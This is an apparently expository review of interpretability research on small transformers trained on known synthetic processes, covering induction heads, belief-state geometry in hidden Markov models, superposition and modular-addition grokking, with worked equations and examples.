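D'Angelo and colleagues' construction for a chain of order *k* has *k* copying heads in the first layer, one for each distance, and a single matching head in the second. Edelman and colleagues trained networks with three heads per layer on order-2 chains. The networks went through four stages: uniform predictions, single-token counts, counts based on one previous token, and counts based on two. Networks with a single head per layer never got past the third stage.

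That doesn't make the extra heads strictly necessary. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) notes that Rajaraman and others have constructed single-head transformers for such data whose depth stays constant as the chain's order grows.

Chen and colleagues studied chains in which the tokens that the next token depends on, its *parents*, can be any subset of a recent window, for instance the tokens one and three steps back. Copying heads bring the window's tokens to each position, and a feed-forward layer then builds a feature from the informative ones alone. The matching head compares these features instead of single tokens. For a simplified transformer with this structure, the group proved that training has three phases. The feed-forward layer first learns which set of parents to use, then each copying head settles on one parent, and finally the matching becomes sharp.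 Changing the process can therefore give a distinct function to a component that is optional in the simplest circuit.

### Attention that reproduces the dependency graph

A Markov chain is a special case of a process in which each position depends on some earlier position, but not necessarily the one just before. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, drew these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each position to any position that depends on it. In one graph, position 2 depends on position 1, position 4 on position 3, and so on. The transition probabilities change with each sequence, but the graph stays the same.

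In two-layer disentangled transformers trained on several such graphs, the first layer's positional weights converged each time to the graph's adjacency matrix, a table that marks each position's parent. Every position therefore attended to its parent, and the second layer then did the usual matching and averaging. In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous token, and the result is a statistical induction head. When each position had two or three parents, the first layer used one head for each parent.

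The explanation lies in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. How fast the attention from position *i* to position *j* grows depends on

g_ij = average of [ Σ P(t | s) · P(x_j = s, x_i = t) / μ(t) ] − 1,

where the sum runs over all pairs of symbols *s* and *t*, P(t | s) is the transition probability, μ(t) is the long-run share of *t*, and the average is over random chains. If *j* is the parent of *i*, this equals the *χ²-mutual information* between the two tokens, a measure of dependence that is zero only if they are independent. Nichani and colleagues proved that it is smaller for every other *j*. The underlying reason is the data processing inequality: tokens that influence *i* only through its parent can't carry more information about *i* than the parent does. The attention to the parent therefore grows fastest and eventually wins.

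For a chain on two symbols, a and b, let λ be the probability of repeating an a plus the probability of repeating a b, minus 1. The expression whose average is g_ij then equals λ^(d+1) for two tokens a distance *d* apart. In the A/B process, λ is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, so the expression equals 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 for tokens one, two and three positions back.

The same expression explains why, shortly before the circuit formed, the positional weights in Edelman and colleagues' networks favoured looking back an odd number of steps, although only one step back is useful. Under a uniform prior, λ is as often negative as positive, so its odd powers average to zero. The average of λ^(d+1) is therefore zero at distance 2, but 1/6 at distance 1 and 1/15 at distance 3. Anyone who examined the network at that point would see some attention to the token three steps back and might infer a dependency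 that the process doesn't have.

The proof covers a simplified network whose layers train one after the other, on graphs with at most one parent per position. The second layer starts with a slight tendency to match identical tokens, and the first layer's gradient is proportional to that tendency. This fits the earlier finding that the copying head depends on the matching head for its training signal.

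*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) tried to recover known dependencies from trained transformers. Attention scores worked fairly well in one-layer networks but were nearly uninformative in deep ones, where a gradient-based method did better. The paper suggests this is because each layer mixes information from several positions, so attention to a position in a late layer is no longer attention to the token that was originally there.

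### The fixed-position objection

In all these tasks, each token depends on tokens at positions or distances that are the same in every training sequence. A head can therefore match the structure of the process by learning one positional rule, which is why Mohammadpour and Franke object that the match holds by design. The proof by Nichani and colleagues strengthens this objection, because a measure of statistical dependence, not causation, drives attention in it. Attention goes to the parent because the parent is always the most informative earlier token in their graphs.

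In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) also criticise the fixed structure, but because the relation between words in natural language changes with the context. They reversed the usual design by keeping the transition probabilities the same in every sequence, so the network can store them in its weights, and varying the distance at which they apply. In some sequences each token depends on the one before it, and in others on the token two or three steps back. The network has to infer this distance, called the *lag*, from the sequence.

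Their solution uses three layers. Suppose the transition probabilities are those of the A/B process, the possible lags are 1 and 2, and the current token is a B with another B one step back and an A two steps back. The process would have produced this B with probability 0.6 at lag 1 and 0.1 at lag 2. The first layer divides its attention in the same ratio, 0.86 to 0.14. The second layer averages these shares over the sequence, so the true lag gradually gets a higher score. In the third layer, a *selective induction head* attends to the token one true lag before the position to predict and copies it. The output layer then looks up the next-token probabilities for the copied token.

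This rule averages shares, whereas the Bayes-optimal rule multiplies probabilities along the sequence. The researchers proved that the true lag has the highest expected share in a few special cases, including two lags, and checked other cases numerically. In tests with five symbols and sequences of 128 tokens, transformers trained from scratch predicted as well as the hand-built circuit. Two-layer networks failed with every arrangement of heads the group tried, and adding layers beyond the third did not help.

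In the trained networks, the attention patterns of the first and third layers were almost identical to those of the construction. The second layer was less clear. When it had fewer heads than there were lags, the trained networks did better than the corresponding construction, and D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion could not work out how, even though the process was fully known and they had an explicit circuit to compare against.

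Selective induction heads partly avoid the objection, because one fixed rule no longer suffices, but the candidates are still a short list of fixed distances. Other recent designs make the dependence more varied. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions with different degrees of influence, and the matching attention patterns form in stages. The positions are the same throughout, so the objection still applies. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), the network has to infer the hidden weights of a mixture from each sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues describe the learned procedure as mirror descent, an iterative optimisation method, carried out as the network reads the sequence. Mohammadpour and Franke's shuffled tokens go furthest in avoiding the objection.

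## How do networks represent the hidden state of a process?

In a Markov chain, the recent tokens are the state of the process, so a network's input contains everything relevant to predicting the next token. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a process whose state never appears in the data. It moves between hidden states at random, and each token is only noisy evidence of the current state.

Many experiments use a small HMM called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits a token, which in state 1 is A with probability 0.6, and B or C with probability 0.2 each. States 2 and 3 work the same way, with B and C as their most likely tokens.

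Optimal prediction of this process depends on every token seen so far, because even the oldest carries a little information about the current state. The *belief state*, the probability distribution over the hidden states given those tokens, is enough to make the optimal prediction.

### Updating a belief after one token

Before any tokens, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is A. The three states emit A with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

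Now suppose the next token is B. The process may have changed state in the meantime, so the probability of state 1 is now

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.48,

and each of the other states has 0.26. Multiplying these by the probability that each state emits B gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. They add up to 0.304, which is the probability that an optimal predictor would have given to B. Dividing by that total gives the new belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

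In general, let T_ij(x) be the probability that a process in state *i* moves to state *j* and emits the token *x*. The new belief in state *j* is then

b′(j) = Σ_i b(i) · T_ij(x) / Σ_i Σ_k b(i) · T_ik(x).

The update uses only the old belief and the new token, so the belief is a sufficient statistic for the whole future. The belief depends on the order of the tokens. For example, the sequence B A leads to (0.513, 0.316, 0.171).

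### Why the beliefs form a shape

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by a fixed rule. An A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one that extends towards the corner for state 1. The probability of state 1 right after an A is between 0.346 and 0.875, whatever came before. B and C do the same for the other two corners.

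A second token maps each of these three triangles onto three smaller ones, and so on. The beliefs that long sequences can lead to therefore form a fractal made up of three distorted copies of itself. The process determines the rules for updating beliefs, so a researcher can draw this fractal before training any network.

The shape can also be much simpler. The Random–Random–XOR (RRXOR) process repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ. It has five hidden states and only 36 possible beliefs.

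### Finding the shape in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of a Mess3 process. Their version has longer-lasting states and clearer tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85 instead of 0.7 and 0.6. They ran the trained network on all possible inputs and recorded the residual stream, a list of 64 numbers, at every position. They also calculated the exact belief at each position. Linear regression then gave the map from activations *a* to beliefs *b* that fitted best:

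b ≈ W·a + c.

The points that this map produced from the final residual stream closely reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce the fractal from almost any data, so the group ran several controls. When they fitted the map to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%, the fractal still appeared. They also shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which keeps the target shape but breaks its link to the sequences. The regression then sent every point to the centre of the triangle. In the unshuffled data, the fractal appeared gradually over training, and the fit improved as the prediction loss fell.

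The Mess3 result has a limitation. Every belief in this process corresponds to a different set of next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would hold enough information to reconstruct the same fractal.

RRXOR separates the two possibilities because the second bit is a coin toss whatever the first bit was, but the first bit still affects the third. Shai and colleagues (2024) compared distances between points in the network's representation with distances between the true beliefs, and found an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. For distances between next-token predictions, R² was only 0.31. So this network represented more than its next prediction. However, the regression could recover the beliefs only from all the layers together, which also gave it several times as many inputs to fit with as a single layer would.

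It is not obvious why training on the next token should produce this. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps only its internal state, would make worse predictions later if it discarded information about the distant future. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, and the group acknowledges that the argument is much less clear for it. Linear readability isn't inevitable either. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. (Many different HMMs can also generate the same sequences, and the group expects the beliefs to be those of a minimal one.)

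All of this is evidence that beliefs can be decoded. Shai and colleagues (2024) state that they did not test whether the network uses those beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates.

### How attention approximates a sequential update

The exact update is sequential, because the belief after nine tokens depends on the belief after eight. An attention layer handles all the tokens at once and can only add up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer could compute instead. Their *constrained update* starts from the long-run probabilities of the states and adds a separate correction for each token:

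belief ≈ P(state now) + Σ_s [ P(state now | token *s* alone) − P(state now) ].

Suppose again that the first version of Mess3 emits A and then B. On its own, the A raises the probability of state 1 from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. The process may have changed state by the next step, so this correction is multiplied by 0.55, which leaves 0.147. The B lowers the probability of state 1 by 0.133, so the estimate is 0.333 + 0.147 − 0.133 = 0.347. For all three states, the constrained update gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), and the exact answer is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

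The factor 0.55 is 1 − 3x, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The theory therefore predicts that attention to a token *n* steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)^n, whichever token it is. In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the attention weights closely followed this rule. The vectors that the head copied from the tokens formed three clusters, pointing towards the three corners of the belief triangle. After the attention layer, the residual stream contained a fractal that matched the constrained update rather than the exact beliefs. The feed-forward layer, working on each position separately, then warped this fractal into the shape of the exact beliefs.

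A one-layer network computes the belief at each position directly from the tokens, without using the belief at the previous position. The result still resembles that of sequential updating.

The theory also links the transition probability *x* to the number of attention heads a network needs. When *x* is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative and the process tends to leave its current state, so an A is evidence against state 1 one step later and for it two steps later. One head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. At x = 0.5, one-head networks predicted worse and represented the shape of the beliefs incompletely. In two-head networks, the heads pushed in opposite directions, and their combined effect alternated with distance as predicted.

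The match is closest when a state emits its most likely token with a probability of no more than about 0.6, and it gradually gets worse as that probability rises. At the higher probability used in the 2024 experiment, the additive formula even gives state 3 a probability of −0.14 after the tokens A B. Piotrowski and colleagues also found that the embeddings at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction, and they don't know why. They have not worked out the feed-forward layer's warp mathematically.

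These networks saw the same HMM throughout training. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, each sequence comes from a new HMM with five hidden states and five symbols, and a ten-token header describes that HMM. A nine-layer transformer came within 0.00016 bits of the exact Bayesian answer on average. Mamba, a newer recurrent design, also did well, but the LSTM, an older one, failed, even though it reads tokens one at a time as the exact update does. The paper suggests that LSTMs can gather evidence about something fixed but can't keep a belief up to date as the hidden state changes.

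The paper describes this task inconsistently. In one part the models predict the next symbol, and in another they are trained to output the distribution over hidden states. If the second description is correct, the training signal itself contains that distribution, so the result would provide little evidence about what next-token prediction produces on its own.

### Several hidden processes at once

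Suppose two independent Mess3 processes run side by side. Together they have nine combinations of states, so a joint belief has eight free numbers (the ninth follows because all nine add up to 1). Two separate beliefs have two free numbers each, or four in total. They contain the same information as the joint belief, because the probability of any combination is the product of the two separate probabilities.

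The saving in dimensions grows quickly with the number of processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five processes: three Mess3 processes and two from a broader family in which three numbers also describe the hidden state but need not be probabilities. A joint belief over all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 5 × 2 = 10. At each step, every process emitted a hidden sub-token, and the program replaced the five sub-tokens with a single number from a list of 432, so the number itself did not show that it stood for five separate things.

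Trained transformers used a smaller representation than the joint one. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, even though they had ample room for the joint representation.

To test whether each process had its own directions, the group varied the sub-tokens of one process while holding the others fixed, and counted the dimensions that changed. The five counts added up to 14, and the changes together spanned 12 dimensions, so the processes overlapped very little. The separation began in the embedding, before any attention. The embeddings varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to describe the five sub-tokens separately.

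The group then linked the processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the sub-tokens of those before it. Separate beliefs about each process are still enough in this case, because the observed tokens reveal every sub-token that influences another process. The networks again represented these beliefs separately.

In a harder test, a random token sometimes replaced the real one. Separate beliefs are then no longer enough, because if one sub-token looks very unlikely, the whole token was probably random, and the other four sub-tokens are weaker evidence too. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When a fifth of the tokens were random, they stayed near that size. With more noise, they later expanded, and the networks predicted better. Shai and colleagues (2026) conclude that transformers have a built-in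 bias toward separate representations. Alternatively, separate beliefs may give the largest early reduction in loss, in which case almost any system that learns gradually would acquire them first.

Counting dimensions by variance can miss information that varies only a little. The main results also don't involve changing the activations, so they show how the networks organise the beliefs but not whether the output depends on them. Still, separate representations would make beliefs much more practical for large models, because a joint belief for natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. This matters for anyone searching for such shapes in language models.

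### Interacting processes, and changing one belief

In November 2026, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the idea to processes that influence each other, which they call agents. Each agent has a hidden state, takes the other's latest output as its input, and produces its own output. They proved that an observer who sees all the outputs can keep a separate belief about each agent if the beliefs start out independent and one of them also covers its agent's next output. They also proved that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two such agents. This description saves dimensions only if the agents are simple.

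In one experiment, each agent passed its output to the next in a ring. A joint belief about five such agents has 59,048 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each agent have 40 in total. With three to five agents, the trained networks used the same number of dimensions as separate beliefs would need, to within one.

Another experiment removed one agent's outputs from the tokens. This entangled the beliefs about the two agents and increased the exact belief from 8 dimensions to about 22. New networks trained on the reduced data needed 27 dimensions on average to account for 95% of the variance, compared with 16 for networks trained on the full data. These numbers don't match the theory closely, but the increase appeared in all ten comparisons. Since the underlying agents were the same, this ties the extra dimensions to the missing outputs.

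Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the networks use the beliefs. Linear probes read both agents' beliefs from a trained network with an R² of at least 0.992. But when the agents swapped roles, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 on an untrained network. The sequences were only eight tokens long, and the constrained update shows that adding up contributions from the tokens, which a probe can do itself, can come close to the right belief.

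The group therefore edited the residual stream, replacing the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged. They then compared the network's output with the prediction Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and this target.

The edits worked only after the group fitted a regression from beliefs to activations, the reverse of what a probe does. A probe finds directions from which one can read the belief, and these may differ from the directions in which the network's activations move when the belief changes. In these networks, the two sets of directions hardly overlapped. The group reports that probes sometimes picked up small variations that mirrored the belief but had "little causal power".

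These edits took place after the last layer, so they show that the output depends on the beliefs, but they don't show how earlier layers compute those beliefs. Steering this way was not effective for some of the processes the group tried.

### A common cause and its two effects

The networks of Mohammadpour and Franke are small enough to trace a belief from the embedding to the output. Their data come in groups of three tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects, called children. Each token has the value + or −. The cause takes either value with probability 1/2, and each child independently matches the cause with probability *p*. The three tokens appear in random order, followed by a separator. Each of the three contexts has its own six symbols and its own *p* (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

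Take the context with *p* = 0.8, and suppose the first token is a + child. The cause is then + with probability 0.8. The other child, its sibling, is + with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the second token is the sibling and it is also +, the odds multiply. Each child alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause is +, so together they give 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 ≈ 0.94. If the children disagree, the probability returns to 0.5.

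The two researchers trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. Every network has two layers with one attention head each, and a residual stream of 16 numbers. For each network, they held out one context, with three choices of context and 15 random starts for each choice. In the held-out context, the network was never trained to predict the cause after both children, because they left the cause out of the loss and hid it from attention whenever it came last. The network still saw the two children there, and it learned to combine two children in the other contexts.

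After training, each token's embedding was roughly the sum of one vector for its variable (the cause or one of the children) and one for its value. Within a context, the + and − tokens differed in much the same direction for all three variables. They were further apart in contexts with a higher *p*, where a token is stronger evidence. The held-out context had the same arrangement.

Activation patching showed that only one of the two attention layers mattered, the first in 31 networks and the second in 14. That layer's attention weights depended on position, not on which tokens were there. After the first two tokens of a group, the layer approximately averaged their embeddings.

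Averaging has two useful effects. The parts of the embeddings that identify the three variables sum to zero, so averaging any two gives a vector that points directly away from the third, from which later layers can determine which variable is still to come. The value parts of two children also reinforce each other if the values match and cancel if they differ.

But an average doesn't record how many tokens went into it. Two + children produce the same value as one:

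| Children seen | Correct probability of a + cause | Correct log-odds | Value after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One + | 0.80 | ln 4 | + |
| Two + | 0.94 | 2 ln 4 | + |
| One + and one − | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

*Beliefs about the cause when* p *= 0.8. Attention preserves the sign of the evidence but loses the count.*

In the trained networks, the final normalisation supplies most of the missing count, and the other components supply the rest. Normalisation divides the stream by σ, which reflects the stream's overall size. Much of that size comes from the part that identifies the variables, and averaging two different variables makes this part about half as long. The divisor is therefore smaller after two children than after one, and dividing by a smaller σ makes the value part larger. If the variable part made up the whole size of the stream, σ would halve and the log-odds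 would double from ln 4 to 2 ln 4, as Bayes' rule requires.

Analysing such a network with the common shortcut of treating σ as a constant would miss most of the counting. Information about the structure of the process is in the embeddings and, unlike in the Markov-chain experiments, none of it is visible in the attention pattern.

### Testing whether one belief drives both predictions

A network could predict the cause and the sibling by two unrelated methods, and a probe might still find something that looks like a belief. If it really uses a single belief about the cause, then changing that belief has to change both predictions in step. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

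2 · P(sibling is +) − 1 = (2p − 1) · (2 · P(cause is +) − 1).

For *p* = 0.8 and a probability of 0.8 for the cause, the right side is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which gives the sibling the same probability as before, 0.68. If an edit raises the cause's probability to 0.9, the sibling's must rise to 0.74.

Mohammadpour and Franke added different amounts of the value direction to the residual stream just after the attention layer that mattered. After one child, the predictions for the cause and the sibling moved together along the line that Bayes' rule requires, and the error was smallest in the context with the strongest dependence. After two children, the same edit shifted the cause's log-odds by more, and the difference matched the boost from normalisation. These results are evidence that the networks use the belief and that normalisation does the counting.

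It isn't evidence that the networks represent the cause *as a cause*, because the data, as with the A/B process, don't reveal the direction of causation. The researchers accept this limit. Their procedure also slightly favours Bayesian behaviour, because for each network they kept the training checkpoint whose predictions were closest to the exact Bayesian ones.

In the held-out context, the networks correctly predicted that the cause was the variable still to come, and they gave it the right log-odds after one child. After two agreeing children, however, their log-odds were higher than after one but less than double. With *p* = 0.8, log-odds of 1.6 times the one-child value, instead of 2 times, would give the cause a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.94. The divergence from the correct answer on held-out predictions was about ten times the average over all predictions, but far below that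 of a random baseline.

The counting mechanism explains the shortfall. In the held-out context, going from one child to two shrank the residual stream only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so normalisation boosted the belief too little. The researchers could not trace this to a particular component. Each component's output was about the right size, but the outputs were slightly misaligned with one another, and the many misalignments added up to the error.

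## What do neurons and feed-forward layers learn from known features?

In the experiments so far, a network had to infer hidden variables from a sequence of tokens. A researcher can instead supply the variables directly, as a list of numbers, so the only open question is where the network stores each one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced the standard experiment of this kind in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), hoping to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

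The input *x* is a list of features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss weights the squared error on each feature by an importance that the researcher sets. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden layer. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the dot products between different features' directions, so they measure how much each feature leaks into the reading of every other. In *superposition*, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and some leakage is unavoidable.

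Without the ReLU, the leakage from representing the extra features would always add more error than representing them removes. With the ReLU, two sparse features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. When only one is active, the other's output is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a ReLU decoder can recover almost all the variance of two such features, while the best linear decoder recovers half.

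### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features and two dimensions, one solution points the feature directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, the dot product is cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 for the rest. Setting every bias to −0.309 exactly cancels the leakage from one neighbour.

| Active features, each with value 1 | Their readings | False readings |
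|---|---|---|
| One | 0.691 | None |
| Two neighbours, 72° apart | 1.000 each | None |
| Two others, 144° apart | 0 each | 0.309 for the feature between them |
| All five | 0 each | None |

*What the pentagon network outputs for different inputs.*

When only one feature is active, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 and all other outputs are zero. When two features 144 degrees apart are both active, the value for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is negative, so the network outputs zero for both. The feature between them receives 0.309 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309, even though it is absent.

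The low reading of 0.691 is easy to correct by making the directions about 20% longer and setting the biases to −0.447, which raises the reading for a single feature at full strength to exactly 1. The trained networks lengthened their directions in this way. These changes do not recover the lost pairs.

The pentagon therefore helps only if features are rarely active together. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and output the average value for the other three. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. At *p* = 0.05, the expected squared error is 0.044 for the pentagon in the table and 0.143 for the alternative. At *p* = 0.5, the errors are 1.47 and 0.75. They are equal at about *p* = 0.27.

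Elhage and colleagues found a similar progression in trained networks whose five features differed in importance. With dense features, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five in a pentagon. The changes can be abrupt. When five features were each active 5% of the time, the best arrangement was a pentagon. Making one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others changed the best arrangement to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. The other four features changed direction although nothing else about them had changed.

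### Features that occur together

In the pentagon, the network can recover two features active at once only if they are neighbours, so it matters which features tend to be active together. Elhage and colleagues also varied this. When features always occurred together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there wasn't. With still less room, the networks merged them into a single direction representing their sum. Features that never occurred together were given opposite directions.

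Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that leakage between features can help a network reconstruct them, whereas the earlier experiments mostly treated it as noise to be filtered out. They kept the same network but took the features from Wikipedia text, where each feature records whether one of 10,000 common words appears in a passage. The features are still known exactly, but their correlations are natural. When the input contained only the word "Beatles", the network reconstructed almost none of it. In real passages, where the band members' surnames often appear too, R² for the word was above 0.5, and leakage from the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

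Correlations can also arrange directions in recognisable shapes. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. The word counts contain the same circle before any training.

The data alone don't determine the shape, however. In a synthetic version with twelve features and circular correlations, networks with fewer than six hidden dimensions learned the circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged the features in opposite pairs, and networks with twelve gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, favours arrangements that exploit correlations, because those arrangements need smaller weights. A researcher who sees no circle therefore can't conclude that the correlations are absent.

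What the network learns also depends on the size of the sample. In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that when the same network trains on a limited number of fixed examples, the feature directions often look messy, while the hidden vectors of the individual training examples form a simple pattern. The network's representation is organised around the examples, even though the process and its features are the same as before.

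### When the hidden layer has neurons

Rotating all the directions in these networks together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the individual coordinates of the hidden layer have no special meaning. The same is true of the residual stream, apart from small effects of normalisation and training. Individual coordinates matter when the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

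Elhage and colleagues built such a network and trained it to output the absolute values of 100 features, using 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the direct solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can cover only 20 features. When the features were always active, each neuron served a single feature. When they were active 10% of the time, a few neurons mixed features slightly, and at 0.1% all of them mixed features heavily. How often features are active in the data therefore affects whether a neuron corresponds to one feature.

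Some of the mixed neurons worked in pairs. In one typical pattern, a neuron reads feature *a* with a weight of 2 and feature *b* with a weight of −½, and its output weights are ½ for *a* and 2 for *b*. If *a* is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the output for *a* but also adds 4 to the output for *b*. If *b* is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which adds the correct 1 to *b* and only ¼ to *a*. A second neuron corrects the large error by strongly suppressing *b*'s output whenever *a* is positive. Ablating only this second neuron would make *b* seem to appear every time *a* did, which would be hard to interpret for anyone who hadn't noticed the first neuron.

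### Adding numbers with waves

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the features. In modular addition they choose only the rule, and the network has to learn useful features itself. The inputs are two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs but reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*.

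The trained network represents each number by waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and *k* is a whole number, the frequency. This places the numbers on a circle, where adding *b* means rotating by the angle wb. The attention and feed-forward layers then use the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights combine these into cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer.

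One frequency separates the candidates poorly. At k = 14, changing the candidate by 1 rotates the wave by 14/113 of a turn, so changing it by 8 rotates the wave by 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it started. A candidate that is off by 8 therefore still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the candidate off by 8 would score 1.40.

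The identities require multiplication, and a neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how this is enough, using a simpler network without attention. Each neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is a phase belonging to that neuron. If the nonlinear function were squaring, the result would be

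2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)],

which contains a wave in the sum a + b. The neuron's output weights form a wave with phase 2φ, and multiplying the two waves gives a term in which φ cancels, cos(w(a + b − c)).

ReLU works in much the same way, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 terms cancel across neurons, leaving |z|, which, like z², is the same for z and −z. To test this, the group trained a network with ReLU on sums modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z| or z² but fell to 4%, about chance, with plain z.

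Each neuron also produces unwanted terms that depend on its phase. These terms cancel when many neurons share a frequency and their phases are evenly spread. He et al. proved that an idealised population of neurons covering every frequency still produces two false peaks, at 2a and 2b. Up to a common factor, the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 23 are 10.5 for the correct answer 8, 4.75 for each of the false answers 6 and 10, and −1 for every other answer.

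### Testing the account by ablation

Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of their transformer to test whether the waves in its weights were a by-product of something else. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

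| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

*Ablations of the modular addition network. A uniform guess has a loss of 4.73.*

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the table are more convincing, because it would be surprising for a network to improve after losing most of what it computes with.

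The group used the same ablations to follow training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss on new pairs stayed flat, but the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies for the pairs it had already fitted. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes grokking this way. He et al. add that in their network the waves were already growing during memorisation, mixed with other frequencies that weight decay later pruned. The memorised and general solutions may therefore be less separate than the earlier account suggests.

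### What the data determine and what chance determines

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) traced the waves, which are not explicit in the training data, to the data's conditional statistics. Adding 1 to either input moves the answer one step round the circle, and this symmetry appears in the leading terms of the gradient. Moving a wave round the circle changes only its phase, so each frequency develops almost independently of the others.

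*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which the researchers built the frequencies into the data. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of one pattern, made from three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last, and its neurons grouped by frequency.

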